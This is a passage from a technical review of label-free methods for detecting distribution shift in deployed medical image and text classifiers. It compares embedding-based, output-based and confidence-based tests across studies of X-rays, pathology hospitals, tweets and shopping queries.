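The six changes were plausible in size, with MMD values within the range that ordinary image alterations produced, though above most of them. But Badea and colleagues altered the embeddings directly, and the altered versions may not correspond to any real X-ray. The experiment proves that an embedding alarm can occur without any effect on the classifier, but it can't show how often this happens in a hospital.

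### Changes that the embedding test missed

The embedding test also missed a change that Badea and colleagues made in a direction outside the 64 retained principal components, in all six attempts (p-values of 0.56 to 0.87). This change did not affect the five logits. But principal component analysis ignores the classifier's weights, so a direction that affects the diagnosis could also fall outside the retained components.

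To create changes that do affect the outputs, Badea and colleagues calculated the smallest change in the embedding that would add 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to all five logits. Adding 1 raises a probability of 5% to about 12.5%, before any recalibration. With the two DenseNets, the embedding test detected five of these six changes and the output-based test detected three. So the embedding test could be more sensitive even when the outputs had changed.

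The result reversed with two other architectures, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS. The output-based test detected all four changes of 0.5 or 1, while the embedding test missed all six changes. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), got worse for the four larger changes.

The outputs were a function of the embeddings, so by the total variation bound the embedding distribution must have changed as well. The test missed this change, perhaps because much of it lay outside the 64 components or because 200 embeddings per sample were too few. With a separate encoder, it would also be possible that the embeddings hadn't changed at all.

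### Alarm rates on altered X-rays

Badea and colleagues then altered the X-rays in ten ways, each at three strengths. They changed brightness, contrast and gamma, added noise, blurred and rotated the images, lowered the resolution, covered the centre, darkened the edges, and combined several mild changes.

The embedding test raised an alarm for 97% of the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration, and the output-based test for 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3 to 7% on unaltered images. Raising the significance threshold from 5% to 10% increased the output-based test's detection rate only to 53%, so few of the cases it missed were close to the threshold. With the other two architectures, the embedding test detected 95% of 60 combinations and the output-based test 60%.

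Because W is known, Badea and colleagues could split each image's change in embedding into a part that affects the five logits and a part in the null space, which doesn't. For the median alteration, the first part made up 12.6 to 13.5% of the squared length of the change, depending on the classifier. For a change in a random direction, it would have been 5/1,024, or about 0.5%. The alterations therefore affected the features that these classifiers use far more than chance would predict, but about 87% of the change had no effect on the five findings.

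These percentages describe geometry and don't measure harm, since even a small movement can push a patient across a decision threshold and a large one can leave every diagnosis the same. The share also depends on which outputs are included, and adding the six other active ones could only raise it.

Models outside medicine show the same disagreement. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested a model that estimates the state of a radio channel. A monitor tracked the model's internal activations and was set to a 5% false-alarm rate. It flagged 59% of the data windows from an unfamiliar type of channel, although the model's errors there were 0.99 to 1.09 times their usual level. The monitor did not detect the rise in errors caused by a moving receiver, which reached 2.7 times the usual level at 60 km/h.

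### Which signals predicted harm

A monitor could still be useful if larger distances went with larger drops in performance. To test this, Badea and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicts the drop from one signal, using nine kinds of alteration and one DenseNet. They then used it to predict the drop that the tenth kind causes in the other DenseNet.

The table shows each signal's average prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm in the fitting data, so values below 1 are better than this guess. "Mean" is the distance between the average of the old values and the average of the new values. F1 uses a threshold that Badea and colleagues fixed in advance.

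| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, mean | 1.038 | 0.936 | 0.603 | 0.679 |
| Embeddings, MMD | 1.112 | 1.030 | 0.570 | 0.609 |
| Logits, mean | 0.705 | 0.629 | 0.931 | 1.094 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.884 | 0.815 | 0.586 | 0.768 |
| Probabilities, mean | 0.459 | 0.301 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.585 | 0.748 |

The change in the average probability was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score and calibration, and the worst for AUROC and F1. The poor result for AUROC makes sense because AUROC stays the same when every patient's probability moves by the same amount.

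MMD on the embeddings was the best predictor for AUROC and F1, and Badea and colleagues conclude that no signal is best for every kind of harm. But MMD on the probabilities beat the average guess in all four columns, and for AUROC it almost matched MMD on the embeddings (0.585 against 0.570). A hospital that could use only one of these signals to estimate harm would have good reason to choose MMD on the probabilities. The evidence is strongest for the Brier score, where, after correction for multiple comparisons, three of the output signals beat both the average guess and a guess based on the alteration's strength. The other columns have no significance tests.

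Making the embedding test more sensitive did not help it predict harm to the Brier score. Increasing the number of components from 16 to 256 raised the test's alarm rate from 92% to 98%, but the error ratio for the mean distance worsened from 0.96 to 1.36.

The embeddings' success at predicting the loss of AUROC may also be fragile. Badea and colleagues split the average movement of the embeddings into the part that affects the five logits and the part that doesn't. The part that doesn't affect the logits predicted the loss slightly better (0.66 against 0.72). It can't have caused the loss, so it probably reflected how strongly the experimenters had altered the images. If a real shift moved only this part, the regression would predict a loss of AUROC that hadn't occurred.

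The classifiers limit how far these results apply. Badea and colleagues set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 in advance, but the DenseNets reached 0.733 and 0.714. They kept both and narrowed their claims. A weak classifier has less performance to lose, which could change the ranking of signals, though the null-space result holds at any accuracy because it is algebraic. The ConvNeXtV2 and MobileViT classifiers did better, at 0.765 and 0.772. With them, MMD on the embeddings also predicted harm to the Brier score better than the average guess (0.588), though the average probability was again best (0.404). All the shifts were artificial, and none involved new patients, a new hospital or a change in how common a disease was.

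### Using a separate encoder

Badea and colleagues tested each classifier's own embeddings, for which W shows exactly which changes matter. If a hospital monitors a commercial classifier with RAD-DINO, no such matrix connects the two networks. Some of the change in RAD-DINO's embeddings will be irrelevant to the classifier, but the 87% figure can't be assumed to apply. The classifier may also respond to details that RAD-DINO's embeddings omit.

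The hospital could estimate the connection by passing its reference images through both networks and fitting a regression that predicts the classifier's logits from RAD-DINO's embeddings. A poor fit would suggest that the encoder retains little of what the classifier uses. A good fit would be less conclusive, because a new scanner might alter the classifier's outputs in ways that never occurred in the reference images.

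The most direct test of a separate encoder is *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025), which monitored three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and the test images came from India. The monitor used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, an object-detection model, and had no access to the three networks. It scored each image by how probable its embedding was among the embeddings of the Cityscapes images.

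Keser and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring Indian images and measured mean intersection over union (mIoU). mIoU is the area where predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
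| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

One ranking of images therefore helped with three different networks. The networks differ in scope but learned the same task from the same data, so they probably have trouble with many of the same scenes. Discarding three quarters of the images brought a modest gain of four to six points, and average pixel accuracy per class rose by only one to two points.

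The ranking was much more informative than a yes-or-no alarm would have been. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the monitor rejected nearly every Indian image, including those on which the networks did relatively well.

Grounding DINO's embeddings also detected shifts far better than the ResNet-50 network's own outputs. For fog, artificial rain, and real and inserted obstacles, the AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00 with the encoder and 0.60 to 0.70 with the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. But Keser and colleagues didn't use entropy to filter the Indian images, so it is unclear which signal better finds the images the network fails on. They also scored images individually and did not run a two-sample test.

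The closest test of a separate encoder on chest X-rays is a simulation by Kore and colleagues, which combined an autoencoder's embeddings with the classifier's outputs. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 or in inpatients. AUROC stayed fairly stable in most of the simulations, so these differences in sensitivity did not reflect how much each change affected the classifier's performance.

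### A change that no label-free monitor can detect

A concept shift, such as a new definition of a disease, can make a model less accurate without changing the distribution of input images. Embeddings, outputs and confidence scores are all computed from the images, so their distributions don't change either, and a test on any of them raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, demonstrated this with models for tabular data, some of it made up of image and text embeddings. They write the fall in accuracy between an old distribution $p_0$ and a new one $p_1$ as

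$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\left(\frac{p_1(x,y)}{p_0(x,y)}-1\right)\ell(x,y)\right]=p_1(M)-p_0(M)$$

Here ℓ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and M is the set of input-label pairs on which it is wrong. Accuracy falls only if these pairs become more common. Suppose a model is wrong on every portable X-ray and right on all others. Its accuracy falls by ten points if portable X-rays go from 10% to 20% of images, and rises by ten points if they go from 10% to zero. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases, so the size of the shift doesn't show whether it lowers accuracy.

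Nguyen and colleagues bound the change in accuracy by twice the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new pairs. Since Δ is the change in the probability of a single event, the bound holds without the factor of two. Neither bound helps a monitor without labels, because both the distance and M depend on y.

In one paper's experiment, the labels of the test data were swapped according to a fixed rule and the inputs were left alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across ten datasets. On nine of them, the monitor's AUROC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value without shift. On the tenth, a dataset of forest types, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79, which the paper attributes to a sampling step that slightly changed the inputs. Changing how common each label was, which does alter the mix of inputs, gave an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the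 ten datasets.

The other experiments included many alarms for harmless shifts. On a dataset of people's incomes, for example, an MMD test raised an alarm every time, even though the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the shifted data than on the original.

One remedy is to require a second signal. Nguyen and colleagues raised an alarm only if their shift test found a change and the model's average confidence had also dropped. The share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. The combined detector of Roschewitz and colleagues instead raises an alarm if either test finds a change, because it is meant to miss as few shifts as possible. Requiring both signals works better for monitoring harm, but it misses harmful shifts when the model stays confident in wrong predictions. It can also raise false alarms, as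 it did on a dataset of bank customers, where confidence fell sharply but accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

### What to do about each pattern

A hospital can learn more by running an embedding test and an output-based test separately than by merging them into one score. In the experiment by Badea and colleagues, computing each signal took only 0.02 to 6 milliseconds for 200 X-rays once the classifier had processed them. A separate encoder would need its own pass over the images. The hospital should leave out outputs that can never change, like the seven inactive ones in the DenseNets. With one test per output and a Bonferroni correction, including them would tighten the threshold from 0.0045 to 0.0028 for no benefit.

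When only the embedding test raises an alarm, Badea and colleagues recommend checking scanner settings, preprocessing, the source of the images, the mix of devices and how software routes the images. They advise against withdrawing the classifier on this evidence alone. But the classifier's predictions may be wrong even if its outputs are stable, particularly if the new images show a disease it never learned. Labelling a sample of recent images would check this, and Kore and colleagues propose using drift alarms to decide when to pay for this labelling.

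When only the output-based test raises an alarm, the classifier itself needs checking. Staff can run stored reference images through it again. If the outputs differ from the original ones, the software has changed rather than the patients. If they match, a likely explanation is a change in how common a disease is, which embedding tests often miss. The remaining possibility is a change in the images that the encoder doesn't capture, which a radiologist may be able to find by comparing old and new cases with unusual scores.

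The case for collecting labels quickly is strongest when both tests raise an alarm, and clinicians could review the classifier's results until the labels arrive. The new outputs may still be correct, for example during an outbreak. Badea and colleagues would recalibrate or withdraw a classifier only with supporting evidence from its outputs, delayed labels or a rule the hospital had set in advance.

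Even when neither test raises an alarm, the hospital still needs to check the classifier's predictions against labels regularly, because neither test would detect a change in the relation between images and diagnoses. A small labelled sample is enough to catch large failures. For a classifier with a known accuracy of 90%, about 70 randomly chosen labelled X-rays give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Having the same chance of detecting a fall to 87% requires about 670 X-rays.

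## Two hospitals with similar shift and opposite effects on accuracy

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examined shift between real hospitals, whereas Badea and colleagues altered X-rays and embeddings artificially. The embeddings shifted strongly at two new hospitals, but the tumour classifier lost much of its performance at one and none at the other.

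The classifier, PathGen-CLIP, is a CLIP-type model that its developers trained on 1.6 million pathology images with captions. Guan and Zhou gave its text encoder two prompts: "An H&E image of a tumor patch", and the same phrase with "normal" in place of "tumor". The model turns a tissue tile x into an embedding of 512 numbers and each prompt c into another, then scales them all to length 1, which gives $\hat z$ and $\hat t_c$. The probability of each class is

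$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\,\hat z^\top\hat t_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\alpha\,\hat z^\top\hat t_{c'})}$$

The fixed number α determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. If α is 100 and a tile has similarity 0.27 to the tumour prompt and 0.25 to the normal prompt, the model gives it an 88% probability of tumour.

Guan and Zhou ran their shift tests on these same image embeddings, so the monitoring encoder was part of the monitored model.

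### The hospitals and the scores

The tiles come from Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals that Grisi and colleagues also used. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) reports that one Pannoramic scanner digitised the slides from three hospitals, and that a Hamamatsu and a Philips scanner each digitised the slides from one of the other two. Guan and Zhou used 33,560 tiles from the three Pannoramic hospitals as the reference set. They list the Hamamatsu scanner for hospital 4 (34,904 tiles) and the Philips scanner for hospital 5 (85,054 tiles). Half the tiles in each set contain tumour.

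PathGen-CLIP was not trained on Camelyon17, so the reference set represents early deployment data on which the model works well. A hospital that buys a commercial model would need this kind of reference set because it usually can't obtain the model's training data.

Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 tiles, half of them with tumour, from each new hospital and measured each batch's distance from the full reference set. They did the same with 20 batches drawn from the reference set. Each batch's score is its distance divided by the average distance of the reference batches, so a score of 25 means the batch is 25 times as far from the reference set as the average reference batch.

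| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 25 | about 25 |
| Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| AUROC of a classifier two-sample test | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in the model's AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The Mahalanobis distance divides the shift in each direction by the reference data's spread in that direction. It was about twice as large at the hospital where the model lost no accuracy as at the other. The classifier two-sample test could not rank the hospitals because its AUROC was close to the maximum of 1 for both, where chance is 0.5. This near-perfect separation is unsurprising because pathology embeddings strongly reflect the source hospital.

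The multiples are large partly because the baseline is narrow. Guan and Zhou compared the reference batches with the same tiles the batches came from, so the two differ only by sampling noise. New slides from one of the three reference hospitals might also score well above 1. A different batch size would change the multiples, as it would the ratios in HistoFID.

### Why a distance doesn't show the direction of the effect

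With two prompts, the formula reduces to a single score for each tile, $\alpha\,\hat z^\top(\hat t_{\text{tumour}}-\hat t_{\text{normal}})$. The model predicts tumour when this score is positive. Movement of the embeddings affects the prediction only by changing this score, whereas the distances measure movement in every direction.

Movement that changes the score can raise or lower the AUROC. Suppose tumour tiles score 1 on average and normal tiles −1, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. If a new scanner raises the score of every tumour tile by 1, the classes move apart and the AUROC rises to 0.98. If it lowers those scores by 1 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.76. If half the tiles are tumour, the average over all tiles moves by 0.5 in both cases, so the distance between the old and new averages is the same. Raising every tile's score by 10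 would make that distance much larger but leave the AUROC at 0.92.

Guan and Zhou therefore call input shift an "unsigned" measure. They don't explain why the Mahalanobis distance was larger at hospital 5, but the embeddings there may have moved in directions where the reference tiles hardly vary. A movement of 0.1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.01, and as 1 where it is 0.1.

### Other classifiers at the same hospitals

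The same images had a different effect on another classifier. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on other tiles from the three reference hospitals. Its accuracy was 0.966 on new tiles from those hospitals, 0.787 at hospital 4 and 0.673 at hospital 5. The DenseNet therefore did worse at hospital 5 than at hospital 4, while the shift at hospital 5 didn't hurt PathGen-CLIP's AUROC. Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the decision threshold, so the sizes of the two models' losses aren't directly comparable.

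In *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues (2022) also trained a DenseNet-121 on data from the reference hospitals. It scored 0.481 at hospital 5, slightly worse than guessing. So even two networks with the same architecture can differ by 19 percentage points on the same tiles.

*WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark version of Camelyon17, uses hospital 5 as the test hospital because that hospital's tiles looked the most different. That choice is consistent with the DenseNet results and the Mahalanobis distance, but it would have poorly predicted PathGen-CLIP's performance.

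### A signal from the model's confidence

Guan and Zhou then looked for a signal in the model's outputs. At the reference hospitals, PathGen-CLIP gave most tumour tiles a probability near 1 and most normal tiles a probability near 0. At hospital 4, the probabilities for both groups moved towards 0.5 and overlapped, while at hospital 5 they stayed well apart.

The confidence-based degradation index summarises this without labels. For n tiles with tumour probabilities $p_i$, its margin form is

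$$\mathrm{CDI}_M=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-0.5|$$

A tile with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.6, and one with 0.53 contributes 0.06. A second form subtracts the average entropy of the predictions from 1, so it also falls as the probabilities approach 0.5. The monitor compares the index for new data with its value on the reference set. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020) had already proposed the general idea of testing the distribution of a model's confidence for changes.

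At hospital 4, the margin index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch, while AUROC fell by 0.23 to 0.25. At hospital 5, the index rose by 0.09 to 0.12 in every batch, and AUROC rose slightly. The entropy form gave the same pattern. The index changed in the same direction as AUROC at both hospitals, and none of the distances could indicate that direction.

The index was a poor guide to the size of the effect, since the larger change in confidence went with the smaller change in AUROC. The fall in confidence at hospital 4 means that the probabilities moved only about three percentage points closer to 0.5 on average. Guan and Zhou treat a negative change as a warning, but without any shift, roughly half of all batches would fall slightly below the reference value by chance, so a usable alarm needs a threshold based on how much the index normally varies.

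The balanced batches also remove a complication that a hospital would face, which is that the overall index changes with the share of tumour tiles. Suppose a model's index is 0.9 on normal tiles and 0.7 on tumour tiles. If the share of tumour tiles drops from 50% to 10%, the overall index rises from 0.80 to 0.88, although the index for each kind of tile is unchanged. That rise would be enough to hide a fall like the one at hospital 4.

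### Confident errors

The index measures distance from 0.5 and ignores which side a prediction is on. Suppose a model gives every tumour tile a probability of 0.95 and every normal tile 0.05, so the index is 0.9. If a new stain moves all the tumour tiles to 0.05, the model misses every tumour and the index is still 0.9. An output-based test would detect this change, because the probabilities, once evenly split between high and low, are now all low. If the normal tiles also moved to 0.95, every prediction would be wrong and the distribution of outputs would be the same as it was originally.

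Less extreme versions occur at hospital 5. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) trained two Gaussian process classifiers on embeddings from the pathology encoder Phikon. Both output a probability of tumour, and they differ mainly in how they approximate the uncertainty in the fitted model.

| Classifier at hospital 5 | Tumour tiles missed | Calibration error | AUROC |
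|---|---|---|---|
| Variational approximation | 30.4% | 0.173 | 0.994 |
| Sampling | 3.1% | 0.021 | 0.992 |

Both classifiers placed most of their predictions near 0 and 1, yet one missed ten times as many tumour tiles as the other. That classifier's AUROC was nearly perfect, but many tumour tiles fell below the decision threshold of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues did not calculate Guan and Zhou's index, but their results show that a classifier can have high confidence despite a serious loss of sensitivity, and that a monitor validated against AUROC could fail to detect that loss.

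It isn't safe to assume that the relation between confidence and accuracy at old hospitals will hold at a new one. *PRISM* (2026) trained classifiers at each Camelyon17 hospital and tested them at each of the others. The average calibration error varied about twice as much across test hospitals as across training hospitals (standard deviations of 0.043 and 0.020). The direction of the error may vary too. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that several recent image networks are underconfident on familiar data, but that findings from web images transfer poorly to biomedical ones.

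Disagreement between models may reveal some confident errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor based on this idea and proves that it detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the shift. The two DenseNets illustrate why it could work. Both were at least 96.5% accurate on the training hospitals, so they disagreed on at most 7% of those tiles. At hospital 5, they were 67.3% and 48.1% accurate, so they disagreed on at least 19%. Disagreement would not reveal mistakes that both models make, though.

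### How much two hospitals can show

The 20 batches from each hospital gave very consistent results, but they aren't independent tests. The batches from hospital 4 contain 100,000 tiles drawn from a pool of 34,904, so an average tile appears in about three of them. According to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025), all the tiles from each new hospital come from ten slides. The batches share those slides, along with the hospital's scanner and staining.

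The experiment provides two data points for the claim that confidence follows performance across hospitals. An index unrelated to performance would have the right sign at both hospitals by chance one time in four.

The choice of unit also affects what counts as a measurable loss. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{N}}$$

where N is the number of independent cases in each of the two samples. For their N of 1,280, this is 4.8 percentage points. It would be 2.4 points for 5,000 independent tiles but 55 points for ten independent slides. The rule is deliberately cautious and applies to accuracy rather than AUROC, but it shows how much apparent precision comes from counting tiles.

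*Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) uses a more suitable design for Camelyon17. It groups 492 slides into 100 constructed cases, treats the case as the statistical unit, and holds out each of the five hospitals in turn. Applying that rotation to PathGen-CLIP would give five hospital-level comparisons instead of two, though three of the hospitals share a scanner.

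### Setting a threshold from simulated failure

A hospital would like to know in advance how large a distance is dangerous. Reference data can't answer this directly because, as *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), the paper on MMC+, points out, they contain no examples of drift. Betthauser and colleagues proposed creating such examples by damaging the reference embeddings:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings, starting with a small amount.
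2. Check a performance measure. Their default is nearest-neighbour recall, the share of each point's nearest neighbours that the noise leaves in place.
3. Increase the noise until the measure falls below a chosen limit, such as 80%.
4. Take the last noise level that passed, and use the distance between the original and noisy embeddings as the alarm threshold.

They tried this on handwritten digits and on satellite images used to estimate poverty.

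| Comparison | Threshold | Distance | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training and test sets | 0.60 | 2.43 | 0.010 |
| Digits, different class proportions | 0.60 | 4.79 | 0.089 |
| Digits, no classes in common | 0.62 | 6.65 | 0.999 |
| Satellite, training set and familiar regions | 0.71 | 3.19 | 0.041 |
| Satellite, training set and new regions | 0.72 | 6.34 | 0.063 |
| Satellite, familiar and new regions | 1.22 | 6.40 | 0.022 |

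Larger distances came with larger losses when the reference set stayed the same. But every comparison exceeded its threshold, including one with a loss of only one percentage point, so the threshold did not separate harmful shifts from trivial ones. The last two rows have almost the same distance, but one loss is nearly three times the other.

Nearest-neighbour recall measures whether a search returns the same results, not whether a diagnosis is correct. Betthauser and colleagues allow other measures, so a hospital with labelled reference tiles could use its classifier's AUROC instead. Random noise would still be a poor model of a new scanner because it spreads over all 512 dimensions, so little of it falls along the direction that separates the two prompts. A much smaller real shift could do more damage if it lay along that direction.

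Guan and Zhou's results show that a better simulation can't make a threshold on distance alone reliable. MMD was about 25 at both hospitals, so a threshold well below 25 raises an alarm at both, and a threshold well above 25 raises no alarm at either. Any threshold on the Mahalanobis distance that detects the accuracy loss at hospital 4 also raises a false alarm at hospital 5.

Newer simulations use more structured changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tests safety classifiers by adding random noise to embeddings, moving them in one fixed direction, or rotating them, each at increasing strength. These tests can show which kinds of change a classifier tolerates, but a hospital would still need to know which kind had occurred. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) changes the relation between variables in tabular data. The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70,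 while standard tests on the affected variables gave no reliable alarm. No distance threshold on those variables would have reliably signalled the drop.

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that a threshold that changes over time can outperform any fixed one. But *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a monitor that adapts without labels to keep its false-alarm rate constant also adapts to slow faults that resemble harmless drift, so its alarm rate stays on target while the fault continues.

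The alternative is to set the threshold on performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with model-generated ones to track the average error since deployment. It raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that this error exceeds its original level by more than a set tolerance, and it limits the probability of a false alarm. A pathology department could then choose the tolerance in clinical terms, such as two more missed tumours per hundred, which it can't do with an embedding distance.

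## Language-model embeddings and shift in text

The same tests apply to text once a language model has turned each message or document into an embedding. Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009 for training models to recognise positive and negative sentiment, has a well-documented shift between its training and test tweets. Its creators gathered 1.6 million training tweets that contained emoticons, labelled each one by its emoticon, then deleted the emoticons. They chose the 359 test tweets by subject and labelled them by hand.

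In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) passed both sets through six language models and plotted the first two principal components of the embeddings. The two sets formed visibly different clouds with five of the models, clearly separated for GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B and partly overlapping for RoBERTa and Falcon 1B. Vargas and colleagues suggest that larger models separate the sets better, but GPT-2 did better than Falcon 1B, which is several times its size. They acknowledge that their method is a visual check, not a test statistic.

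They also trained GPT-2 to classify sentiment, both by fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, and by linear probing, which trains only a final layer on frozen embeddings.

| Training method | Training tweets | Accuracy on hand-labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20,000 with emoticon labels | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 with emoticon labels | 84.1% |
| Linear probe | 300 labelled by hand | 86.3% |
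| Fine-tuning | 300 labelled by hand | 83.7% |

When only emoticon labels were available, fine-tuning GPT-2 beat the probe by 5.4 percentage points, so it helped. Vargas and colleagues conclude that what GPT-2 learns from the emoticon tweets doesn't help on the other tweets and even hurts performance, but they base this on comparing the 84.1% with the 86.3%, which differ in both method and training tweets. Comparing the two probes shows the shift more clearly. The probe trained on 300 matching tweets scored 7.6 points higher than the one trained on 20,000 emoticon tweets.

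The shift did not lower accuracy, however. The model fine-tuned on emoticon tweets scored 83.5% on held-out tweets of the same kind, slightly less than on the hand-labelled tweets. Emoticons are unreliable labels, which may have lowered the score on the held-out tweets.

### Testing 359 tweets against 1.6 million

An MMD test on the leading principal components would give the missing p-value. In each permutation, 359 randomly chosen tweets would serve as the test set.

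As with a hospital's small sample of new X-rays, the smaller set limits the power. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations along one known direction, the expected z-score with m and n tweets is

$$z=0.1\sqrt{\frac{mn}{m+n}}$$

This gives 1.34 for 359 tweets against 359 training tweets, 1.81 against 3,590, and 1.89 against all 1.6 million. A random sample of a few thousand training tweets is therefore almost as good as the full set, and using the full set would require about 1.3 trillion comparisons between training tweets alone.

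Unequal samples also affect the principal components. If a share π of the pooled tweets comes from the test set, and the two sets' averages differ by δ along some direction, the difference adds π(1 − π)δ² to the variance in that direction. This is 0.25δ² with equal samples but only about 0.0002δ² with all the tweets. The leading components would then mostly reflect how emoticon tweets differ from each other, and the reduction could discard the direction that separates the two sets. Fitting the components on equal samples avoids this.

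Accuracy on the full data would be meaningless in a classifier two-sample test, because a classifier that always guessed "training set" would be right 99.98% of the time. Vargas and colleagues ran a balanced version in an appendix, though they didn't present it as a formal test. They trained a linear probe on 200 tweets from each set and tested it on 319 others. With GPT-2's embeddings, the probe was 91.4% accurate. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so this is very strong evidence of a shift.

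A GPT-2 with random weights reached 86.9% on the same task. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but its output still depends on which words a tweet contains and how many. Much of the difference between the two sets may therefore be in vocabulary and length.

### Three years of shopping queries

In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*, Amazon researchers monitored a deployed classifier that decides whether a sentence is about shopping, for example searching for an item or checking its price. They trained it on about 800,000 labelled sentences, divided about three years of data into months, and measured how far each month's BERT embeddings had moved from those of the development data.

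One drift measure averages the embeddings in each small batch and then applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the averages. Averaging makes a change in the mean easier to detect because it removes much of the variation between sentences. But it can hide other changes. If reviews that were all neutral became half very positive and half very negative, the batch averages might stay about the same.

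The algorithm as printed pools old and new data, resamples the pool at random, splits the result in half and computes the MMD between the halves. It then reports an average of these values as the drift, whereas an ordinary test uses them only as a baseline for the MMD between the old and new data. The values rise somewhat with a real shift, because the pool becomes more varied, but they should be much less sensitive to it than the MMD between the old and new data.

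Monthly drift correlated with the classifier's cross-entropy, a measure of error in its predicted probabilities, at 0.77 and with its AUROC at −0.65. The researchers conclude that the method can accurately predict a decline in performance. However, drift rose over the three years while AUROC fell, and any two quantities with steady trends will correlate. There are also only about 36 monthly values. The evidence would be more convincing if months with unusually high drift for their date also had unusually poor performance.

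The researchers also used the method to choose data for retraining. They had a larger model label the production samples with the most drift, then retrained a second system that classifies requests. On a test set of requests that the system should reject, the share it wrongly accepted fell from 73.2% to 59.7%. Choosing new samples by clustering gave 61.9%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the drift measure.

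The researchers compared encoders by changing the proportions of world and sports news in one dataset, and of five-star and one-star reviews in another. Two BERT models and two sentence encoders all gave a larger MMD as the proportions moved away from half and half. The MMD tended to rise sooner with the sentence encoders and the larger BERT. Both experiments changed the topic of the texts or the opinion they expressed, so they don't show how the encoders respond to changes in style.

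*Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans et al., 2021) reports that tests on whole embeddings, including MMD, detected drift better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on one dimension at a time. Testing each of BERT's 768 dimensions with a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.000065, which makes a small change spread over many dimensions easy to miss. Feldhans and colleagues also found that the detectors worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions. *Investigation of Drift Detection for Clinical Text Classification* reports that both kinds of test detected changes in drug reviews, and uses repeated sub-sampling to make the results more stable.

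### MAUVE

Some of the best controlled evidence on text embeddings comes from research on MAUVE, a measure of the gap between two collections of text. Pillutla and colleagues introduced it in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-generated text with human text. The method embeds every text, usually with GPT-2, and groups the embeddings from both collections into clusters. It then compares the share of each collection in every cluster, p for one collection and q for the other. For a mixture r = λp + (1 − λ)q, it calculates how far each collection is from the mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

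$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with coordinates exp(−s·KL(q‖r)) and exp(−s·KL(p‖r)), where s is a scaling constant, often 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 when the two collections have identical shares in every cluster and close to 0 when they have almost no clusters in common.

Suppose the old texts divide 50/50 between two clusters and the new texts divide 80/20. At λ = 0.5, the mixture is 65/35, the two divergences are about 0.047 and 0.054, and the point is (0.76, 0.79). If the old and new texts shared no cluster, both coordinates would be about 0.03.

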